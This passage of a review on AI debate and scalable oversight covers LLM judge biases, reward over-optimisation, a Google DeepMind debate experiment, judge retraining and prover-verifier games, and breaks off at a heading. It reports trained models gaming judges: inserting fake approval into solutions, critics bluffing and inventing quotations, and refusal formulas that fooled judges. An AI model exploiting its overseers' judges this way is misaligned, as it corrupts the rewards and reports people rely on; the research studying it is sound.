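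An argument's length, position in the transcript and confidence of tone should not affect the verdict. Elasky and colleagues list known biases of model judges towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text like their own. Researchers can check for such biases by padding an argument without adding content, which should leave the verdict unchanged. They also need to check that inserting a fallacy changes the verdict, because a judge that never changed its verdict would pass the padding test. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes both kinds of test and subtracts the changes that would have occurred by chance.

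Stronger models do better on such tests without passing them all. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the more accurate judges, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Asking the same model several times helps less than one might expect, because its errors tend to repeat. If *n* votes have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

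*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The study measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of one Qwen model on a test set for judges. At that level, eight votes are worth barely more than one. For MiniMax, with correlations around 0.7, they are worth about 1.4. Repeated votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. Mixing models from different companies didn't make the errors independent either.

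### When the judge has many rules to apply

A developer could write all of these requirements into the judge's instructions. But Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, give a reason to doubt that a model will apply each rule in a long list as it would apply that rule alone. They simplified 57 rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour and asked six judge models whether the AI in each of 500 conversations had broken any. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

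The researchers score a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. A judge is consistent on a conversation if its score for the whole list of rules equals the highest score it gives any single rule when it checks each rule in a separate call. The models were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and on 40 to 80% when it had all 57.

Some of this growth follows from the number of checks. A judge that wrongly reported a violation in 1% of its single-rule checks would report at least one in 44% of conversations after 57 independent checks. But chance errors would go in both directions, and nearly all the significant changes on individual rules went towards leniency. The study also can't show which verdict is right, since no correct answers exist for these rules, and a judge that checks one rule at a time may be too strict.

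Telling the models to work through every rule before deciding made three of them more consistent and two less. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B about each rule separately, combined the answers into a verdict on the whole list, and rewarded the model for reaching that verdict when it saw all the rules together. On new conversations, its inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it became more consistent mostly by changing its overall verdicts to match its rule-by-rule ones. Its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

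This training used no human verdicts or correct answers, so it would work on questions nobody can answer. It makes a judge consistent, which doesn't help if the judge is wrong about the individual rules.

Rewriting the rules also helped. An automated procedure revised the list while the judge stayed the same. With the two best versions, about a fifth of the conversations became consistent and 4% became inconsistent. Both versions added rules about which rules take priority. For a debate judge, such a rule might state whether an unanswered objection outweighs a verified quotation. However, none of the conversations were debates, and the researchers didn't train any other model against the improved judge.

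### Does the judge need less data and ability?

Results so far give some support to Irving and colleagues' expectation that a model trained to judge needs less data than the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on about 1,600 human verdicts and their debaters on about 15,000 pairs of speeches. Khan and colleagues improved GPT-3.5 as a judge with only 569 transcripts.

These figures come from a single reading task, though, and from debaters who hadn't spent long looking for the judge's weaknesses. Suppose one debate in 200 contains a certain misleading trick. A sample of 1,600 verdicts then includes about eight examples, which is too few for the model to learn how people respond to the trick, and getting all eight wrong would barely lower its average agreement with them. If the trick works on the learned judge, the debaters may soon use it in most debates. The number of verdicts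 needed therefore depends on how hard the debaters search for such tricks, and developers may have to keep collecting verdicts during training.

The evidence on ability is harder to interpret. Arnesen's judge was a much stronger model than the debaters and was at a disadvantage only because it couldn't see the story. Elasky and colleagues' pairings are a better test, because their debaters were better at the tasks than their judges and nothing was hidden from the judges. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, against 62.5% for the model that debated, and it still benefited from the debate. The smallest Qwen judge solved 52% of its programming problems by itself and didn't benefit. A judge can evidently benefit from debate even when it is far worse than the debaters at solving the problem, provided it can check a specific claim about the solution and does so. Training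 on debate verdicts might teach a weak model to do this, but these judges had no such training.

### Counting human judgements

Another way to save human effort is to change the rules of debate so that each debate needs very little of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. The debaters consult their own predictions of what people would say, learned in earlier training, while the verifier, which is the same role as the judge, consults actual people. Only the verifier's questions require human labels, so the theory counts only those.

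In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and a person checks that step. If the task is to draft a 5,000-sentence contract, a person might read a few sentences, and that number doesn't grow with the length of the contract. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater's work is limited as well. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocol requires that people could have checked every step, given enough time.

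People often disagree about a step, so in a second version of the protocol Alice states the probability that a person would agree with it. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. She estimates that three people in four would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the researchers ask human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

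How closely the model has to match the human judge depends on a number *K*, which measures how far small errors in individual judgements can move the final answer. If changing every judgement's probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K*ε, the protocol needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*². The square comes from ordinary sampling error, since measuring a proportion ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many people. The number of judgements is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol it is about 20 million for one disputed step, even when *K* is 1. Those constants were chosen to make the proof work and could probably be far smaller, but an argument in which small errors add up would still need many judgements.

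Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count something else, namely how many bits the judge has to read. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity. Suppose a circuit of *m* simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then three of Alice's values, the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

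log₂ *m* + 3.

The judge can't do much better than this in general. A judge who makes *q* yes-or-no readings, choosing where to make each one based on the earlier results, can reach at most 2^*q* different places across all possible results. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, *q* must be at least log₂ *n*. For an input of a million bits, that is about 20, the figure Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for the judge's work. The number of readings grows slowly with the length of the computation, and a circuit with a trillion gates would take about 43.

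These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows each step the judge takes to reach a verdict. The second assumption isn't true when the judge is a person or a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both assumptions as open problems, along with whether debates between real models follow the same pattern.

Real arguments also differ in how much depends on each piece. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the sound papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support a false claim, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by picking one at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single bad paper would overturn the claim, and Bob would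 have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this fragile. If every paper's soundness depends on a similar vote, three layers deep, Bob's chance in each run is 1 in 64. In 64 runs, with one human check per run, he would catch the lie about 63% of the time, whereas checking everything would take nearly a million human checks. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgement as a black box.

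These savings are per debate. A million training debates with one human check each would still need a million checks, so developers would probably give most of them to a learned judge. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens if the oracle is a flawed model. A learned judge that assesses 99% of sentences correctly would get roughly 50 wrong in a 5,000-sentence contract. These errors matter in this protocol because a dishonest Bob needs to find only one sentence that the judge will wrongly reject, even if every sentence is sound.

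## What happens when debaters are trained against a frozen judge

If training lasts long enough, even a small mistake by a frozen judge can lead debaters to exploit it in nearly every answer. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns slightly more reward than honest work, and that each training step raises the odds of using the trick by 2%. After 100 steps, fewer than one answer in a hundred contains the trick. After about 350 steps half do, and by step 600 nearly all do. If only one answer in a million had contained the trick at the start, it would still appear in half of the answers after about 700 steps.

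These numbers are invented, but they show that an error too rare to matter in a test before training still causes trouble, only later. *EvoRS* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models, which can be accurate on a fixed set of answers but stop giving useful rewards once the model being trained has changed.

### Over-optimising a fixed judge

Researchers call the outcome over-optimisation: the judge's score keeps rising after the quality of the work has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to score well with one of the smaller ones. The large model's score for the answers first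 rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here *d* is the distance between the language model and its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the small model's errors cancel it. The score peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. A larger reward model has a smaller β, so the score still peaks, but at a higher value and a greater distance.

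Random errors alone wouldn't produce this fall in quality. If the judge's score were the true quality plus ordinary independent noise, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the judge must overrate certain kinds of answer, and training must move the model towards them.

Language models acting as judges show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores move in opposite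 directions.

Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would work every time. Scores still declined, but by less. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full list.

A better judge can also make the problem harder to see. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a score with judges that score immediately. Fine-tuning the judges greatly narrowed the gap in how well the two kinds agreed with a stronger reference judge. Models trained with the immediate judges still showed the usual rise and fall. Models trained with the reasoning judges, however, scored highly even with the reference judge, because these models had learned a formula for refusing requests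 and justifying the refusal that fooled it too. One small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing test marked by another model.

Developers could keep retraining the judge, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round. Debate instead keeps the judge fixed and adds an opponent who gains by pointing out what the judge has missed. In their post about the Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Their experiment tests whether an opponent can prevent the debaters from exploiting the judge's flaws.

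### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues published the study in August 2026. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. The judge's eight votes set the rewards, *r* for the generator and 1 − *r* for the critic. Working alone, the judge solved about 66% of the mathematics problems. The debating model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

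The weaker judge reflects how Kenton and colleagues expect developers to train models, using current models to supply the rewards for the next generation. People would design the debate rules and audit the results instead of judging each answer.

The study compares three ways of training the generator. In debate, the judge reads the solution and a critique. In the baseline, ordinary RLAIF, the same judge reads only the solution. In RLVR, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, which gives an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve. Only RLVR uses the correct answers in training. Half the problems are used for training and half for testing.

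To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict matches the ground truth and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to it. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct and *q* the share that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts correct answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, the coefficient equals

(*a* − *b*) √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))].

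The difference *a* − *b* is the reward gap from the three-number model. Suppose 75% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.6. If the generator learns to make wrong answers convincing enough that the judge accepts 90% of them too, the average reward rises to 0.90 and the coefficient falls to 0, while the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 70%.

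### Higher accuracy that lasts

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
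| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers (RLVR) | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

The difference between debate and the baseline is about two percentage points. Relative to the distance between the baseline and RLVR, it is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45,

so debate recovered about 45% of what the generator lost by learning from a judge instead of the correct answers. This percentage is less certain than the difference itself, because it depends on a single RLVR run. If the true RLVR figure were 75.9%, the share would be about 65%.

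Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, although the problem's difficulty affects them all. The debate runs also varied in word limit and prompt, whereas the baseline runs differed only in random seed.

The lack of a decline matters more than the two points. A developer who had the correct answers could stop training the baseline when its accuracy peaked and lose little. On the tasks debate is meant for, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, because they see only the reward, which keeps rising. Debate takes longer to reach its best accuracy, because the updates are smaller and half of each batch trains the critic, but a developer who trains too long loses less accuracy.

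Kenton and colleagues also tested earlier and later versions of each debater against each other, since a steady win rate could mean that both sides had stopped learning or that both were still improving. The generator improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%, after which the results were fairly stable. They saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

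### What the judge missed and what the critic found

The baseline generator learned to add commentary to its solutions that imitated a judge or critic approving them. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One published example is a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The generator counted 2⁷ = 128 cases, because each of letters 1 to 7 either remains in the pile or doesn't, and assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the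 others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the cases gives 704. The judge accepted 128, although its explanation put letter 9 last, which contradicts the generator's solution.

Nobody had a reason to ask the judge about letter 9. In a debate on another problem, the critic did raise the decisive point. The task was to find the smallest possible product of two expressions in positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, given that the expressions add up to 8. The generator found a lower bound of about 3.62 for one expression and calculated the product at that bound, which gave about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97. The critic objected that no positive numbers reach the bound, because a certain cubic equation would need three positive roots and has only one real root there. The judge tried several ways to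 find the true minimum and failed, but it confirmed the critic's objection and ruled against the generator.

This is close to what Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018, because the judge couldn't solve the problem but could check one claim about it. In a third example, the critic attacked a correct solution by claiming it handled a special case inconsistently. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each outcome occurred.

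The judge's instructions made its task harder than necessary. It had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number, so a judge who accepts an objection may still have to work out the answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. If the judge had to decide whether every step was sound, finding one bad step would be enough to reach a verdict.

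### A weaker judge and a third turn

To test whether debate helps more when the judge is weaker, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They then compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the generator.

The weakened judge deteriorated most without a critic, less with one, and least with the rebuttal, and the generator's accuracy rose in the same order. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's coefficient started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. This suggests that how fast a judge deteriorates affects the final accuracy more than its starting level does, although a poor start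 slows learning. Preliminary experiments with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal.

The transcripts look less encouraging than the scores. When the judge was weakened and the generator couldn't reply, the critic mostly bluffed, often successfully, including by inventing quotations from the solution. When the generator could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but the generator also turned to emphatic and accusatory language. So the rebuttal improved the verdicts but didn't make either debater's later speeches more honest.

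### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another experiment, the prompt instructed the generator to hide a subtle error in each solution and end with a wrong answer. Its accuracy started far lower, but during training it gradually learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a generator with the normal prompt. This happened with and without a critic, though the judge again resisted exploitation better with one. With the weakened judge, the baseline spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt, and after that it mainly learned to exploit the judge.

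The researchers also told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. Training still made the generator about as accurate as in a debate with normal prompts, because a correct solution was the easier way to win. But the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, because the judge kept believing them and the critic was rewarded for it.

The rewards also overrode the critic's instructions to be honest. The critic often conceded at first but rarely did late in training. Critics with the more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way.

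Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test of misalignment. A model can easily unlearn an instruction in a prompt when following it lowers the model's reward. A model that itself aimed to mislead might behave well as long as the judge could catch it, and this experiment doesn't test that case.

### The critic learns to exploit the judge

All of these results depend on limiting the critic. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They think this would probably happen by default when current models train by debate.

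In the three-number model, such a judge's *r* − *s* is close to zero, so the generator has almost nothing to learn from. The baseline fails because the judge accepts too many wrong answers, whereas the unrestricted critic causes the judge to reject correct ones.

The solution was to limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning or to the generator's first solution. Training was stable at all three settings, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even under the limits, the critic learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether a number has to be real. These objections sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

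A word limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can show in one sentence that a bound is unattainable, but some errors take a page to explain, and a critic with 150 words can't expose them. A generator could learn to make such errors, and this wouldn't show up in the verdicts or the reward. Competition problems are relatively short, so the problem would probably be worse in a long research project.

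### Does the critic need to learn?

Some preliminary experiments used a frozen critic, which attacked the solutions but never changed. They did no better than the baseline, and some did worse, whether or not the rules allowed draws. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train together with the generator. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments suggest otherwise, because an ordinary critic worked about as well as an optimised one.

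A difference in method could explain this. Best-of-N sampling picks among solutions to one question at a time, so it can't discover a trick that works on every question, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledge. Reinforcement learning can discover such tricks, and the Google DeepMind study has evidence that it does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, RLVR raised accuracy quickly on those problems but did worse on new ones. Training on a judge's rewards carried over to new problems much better. The researchers suggest that mathematical skill tends to be specific to a kind of problem, while a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems. A frozen critic never adapts to a generator's general trick, whereas a critic in training can learn to point it out.

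That explanation is plausible but untested. The frozen-critic runs were preliminary, and the study describes them in a single sentence.

Two attempts to improve the baseline without an opponent also failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would make a wrong one look worse. The generator exploited this judge faster than the normal one, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. But accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, so breaking a solution into steps evidently doesn't help much when nobody points out the wrong step.

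### A critic trained on the correct answers

The critic's reward levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic had run out of ability. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. One version rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right. The other rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones.

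The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The rewards for these two tasks aren't directly comparable, and the researchers don't know why progress was slow. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

This is the least encouraging result in the study because the critic had every incentive to be honest. Training can evidently give the critic the skill at classifying answers that Elasky and colleagues found necessary, but it doesn't teach a frozen judge to check the critic's claims. The judge was hard to convince of the truth, but this gave it little protection against manipulation because long critiques easily overwhelmed it.

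### A similar experiment with a different outcome

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. They trained a Qwen3-30B model as both generator and critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic also became better at exploiting the judge with spurious objections.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
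|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Largely within the debaters' ability at the start |
| Debaters' private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, then fell | Rose |
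| Accuracy with a critic | Rose and held | Rose |
| Judge with a critic | Held up for longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

In the longer of the two debate formats, the critic spoke again after the generator's rebuttal. With the Llama judge, verdicts in this format began to deteriorate sharply after about 50 training steps. The critic sometimes appeared to agree at first, then attacked in the final turn, when the generator could no longer answer. The Qwen judge's verdicts held up for longer but eventually deteriorated too.

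Accuracy rose even as the judge got worse because the updates depend only on differences in reward between solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, nearly all solutions lose, but correct ones still earn more on average. Accuracy should keep rising as long as such a difference remains.

The length limit on critiques is the most obvious explanation for the disagreement. A 768-token critique can hold several hundred words of rhetoric. Kenton's critic also dominated when it could write freely, so the two studies agree on this point more than their headline results suggest.

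The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen model had already largely mastered both solving and judging the problems, which led Wells's team to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real flaws to find and can win only by bluffing, so training teaches it to bluff. On harder problems, looking for real mistakes succeeds more often. Some of the accuracy gain in the Qwen experiment could also come from the model learning to work within the reasoning limit, which would improve its score even with a poor judge.

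Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Wells and colleagues published curves from only one run of each method, and they had spent more effort refining the prompts for debate than for the baseline. A run on hard problems with a long limit for the critic, and another on easy problems with a short limit, would do much to settle the question.

### What an opponent can do for a judge that doesn't learn

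An opponent can help a judge by pointing out a mistake that the judge missed but would recognise once shown. The assumption about letter 9 and the unattainable bound were both mistakes of this kind. One remark is enough to expose each, and a critic rewarded for finding such mistakes saves the judge from searching for them. As the generator starts to make new errors during training, the critic can learn to look for those too.

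The opponent can't change how the judge responds once it has heard the argument. If the judge prefers long or emphatic speeches, both debaters will learn to give them. If it can't follow a correct objection, repeating the objection won't help. The experiment with true labels suggests that some of this judge's errors may be of that kind.

The opponent also can't protect the judge from the last speech, which nobody answers. In Kenton's main experiment the critic spoke last, and most of the manipulation was in its critiques. When the generator got a rebuttal, it could expose the critic's bluffs, but then nobody answered the generator's own rhetoric. A longer debate only moves the unanswered speech to a later turn. Designers can limit the damage by keeping the last speech short.

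Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, which is reasonable as long as correct answers still score higher than wrong ones. On mathematics, they could confirm this with the answer key. They could also see from the win rate alone that the unrestricted critic was dominating, but they would have needed more than a win rate to know whether the limited critic was making the generator more accurate.

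For open-ended tasks, they propose replacing the answer key with a stronger judge that takes no part in the training. But in the creative-writing experiment by Liu and colleagues, models learned tricks that also worked on stronger judges they had never trained against, so the plan may fail. Developers would therefore probably have to choose the word limits and other rules using problems with known answers, and hope that the same rules keep a frozen judge reliable on problems without known answers.

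## Updating the judge while the debaters learn

Developers can retrain the judge from time to time on the debaters' newest arguments instead of freezing it. Retraining can correct faults that an opposing debater can't, such as a preference for long speeches. But it needs a steady supply of labels, and it changes the rewards while the debaters are still learning.

### How a judge becomes outdated

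A judge learns which features of a speech are more common on the correct side, and the debaters then learn to produce those features whether or not they are right. Suppose that in the judge's training debates, 40% of speeches for the correct answer contain a worked example, against 10% of speeches for the wrong one. A speech with a worked example has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of being on the correct side, and the judge learns to rely on this. Because worked examples win debates, the debaters use them more, until 90% of speeches on both sides contain one. A speech with a worked example now has only a 50% chance of being on the correct side, but the judge still treats it as 80%. The judge would still do well on the old debates, so testing it on those wouldn't reveal the problem.

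The judge's rule was sound here until the debaters trained against it. In other cases, the debaters produce something that was rare in the judge's training data. For example, the generator trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to add fake approval to its solutions. A judge trained on solutions from the start of that run would probably have seen few examples of this.

### The training loop

The loop has seven steps:

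1. Train the debaters against the current judge for a while.
2. Have the newest debaters argue about questions set aside for the judge.
3. Collect fresh labels for some of these debates. A label is a person's verdict or, in experiments with known answers, the correct one.
4. Compare the current judge's verdicts with the labels, to see how outdated it has become.
5. Retrain the judge on most of the labelled debates, mixed with older ones.
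6. Test the retrained judge on the debates left out of its training.
7. Return to step 1 with the retrained judge.

The test in step 6 is easier than it looks because its debates come from debaters who trained against the old judge. Those debates contain the tricks that fooled the old judge and perhaps none that would fool the new one. A stricter test is to train a debater against the new judge and count the training steps it needs to find a trick that fools that judge.

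How often to update the judge depends on how many human verdicts are available. With 10,000 verdicts, a developer could retrain the judge fifty times on 200 new verdicts each, or five times on 2,000. Frequent updates give the debaters less time to exploit each mistake, but 200 verdicts may include too few examples of a new trick for the judge to learn from. A compromise is to collect a small sample of human verdicts regularly and retrain only when the judge's agreement with them drops. If the judge agreed with people on 85% of debates after its last update and agrees on 70% of the next 100, the drop is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of an agreement rate measured on 100 debates is about 4 points.

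The debaters' win rates can also reveal manipulation of the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater learning to do this might suddenly start to win every time it speaks first. They add that the warning would come too late if the first successful manipulation freed a dangerous system from control.

Old debates are worth keeping in the judge's training data. A judge that trains only on the newest debates may forget how to handle tricks the debaters have stopped using, and the debaters can then return to them. The old labels also remain valid, because a transcript doesn't change after somebody has judged it. Irving and colleagues suggested keeping a pool of old opponents for a different reason, which is to preserve the debaters' ability to refute lies. The pool helps the judge remember old tricks only if those opponents' debates also go into its training data.

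Retraining can make the debaters and judge go round in circles. In a simplified game, let *x* be how much more the debaters use a trick than they would at equilibrium, and let *y* be how much more lenient the judge is towards it. The debaters use the trick more when the judge is lenient, and the judge becomes stricter when the trick is common. If both learn at the same time with step size η, each step changes them to

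*x* + η*y* and *y* − η*x*.

Squaring these and adding them gives

(1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²),

so every step takes the pair slightly further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps. With steps a quarter of the size and four times as many of them, it grows by only 13%. If the judge and debaters take turns, as in the loop above, the cycle stops growing but doesn't die out.

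Real training is far more complicated than this, but the example shows why smaller updates can help. Kenton and colleagues made their updates smaller for the same reason, although they trained two debaters and kept the judge fixed.

### The warning about joint training

In their 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random pixels and then stopped training it. They could have continued training it on the pixels the players chose, with the correct digit as the label. The judge might then have learned to distrust the pixels that make a 5 look like an 8. They warned that joint training would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it assumes somebody knows the truth during the game.

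The warning applies fully when the labels are the correct answers to the questions under debate. If the debaters then become honest, the labels may be the reason. The warning applies less when the judge learns from one set of questions with known answers and the debaters argue about another. The second set doesn't need known answers, but the judge's skill has to carry over to it.

When the labels are verdicts that people give after reading the debates, the warning doesn't apply, because people can judge a debate without knowing the answer. But people make mistakes. Suppose they judge 80% of the newest debates correctly, and the retrained judge agrees with them on 90%. If there are only two possible verdicts, the judge's accuracy is between 70%, if it disagrees with people only when they are right, and 90%, if it disagrees only when they are wrong. Further retraining can raise the agreement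 to 100%, and the judge's accuracy will then be 80%.

That 80% may also fall as training continues. Retraining the judge removes the reward for tricks that fool it but not people, while tricks that fool both are still rewarded. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after ordinary RLHF, and a judge that copies people more closely could make this worse.

On the other hand, people read the debate before giving their verdict, so a better critic can improve the labels. As in the three-number model, the labels improve only if people accept real flaws more often than bluffs. Otherwise, updating the judge on new verdicts only trains it to repeat people's mistakes.

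### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games are related to debate. A prover justifies an answer, and a verifier, who plays the judge's role, decides whether to believe it. Anil and colleagues connected these games with AI alignment in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They proved that some versions of the rules lead to better equilibria than others, and tested the idea on toy problems.

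Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran a full training loop of this kind with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker reader could check. They call this property legibility and break it into two requirements. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it.

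Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers collected solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. They trained the verifier to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones.
3. They trained the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. A prompt assigned it one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to be correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role it had to be wrong and convincing.
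4. They added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models restarted from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's training data changed. The total amount of data stayed the same, with equal shares for the earlier rounds, and these proportions were the main setting the researchers tuned. They also split the problems into two sets so that the verifier and prover never trained on the same problem. Otherwise, the verifier could have given good rewards by memorizing the right answers, without learning to check solutions.

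The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role. Let *c* be 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is

*cV*′ if *V*′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise.

For example, a helpful prover earns a reward of 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for a wrong one with the same score. A solution less convincing than average earns −1 even if it is correct, which is lower than the reward for the convincing wrong solution.

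Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about Stackelberg equilibria in an idealized version of the game. In such an equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, taking into account the other's best response. When the verifier commits first, an equilibrium exists if and only if completeness and soundness are both achievable. The proof assumes the prover can be any deterministic function, which is not true of a language model, and it does not guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

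### Did retraining make the verifier harder to fool?

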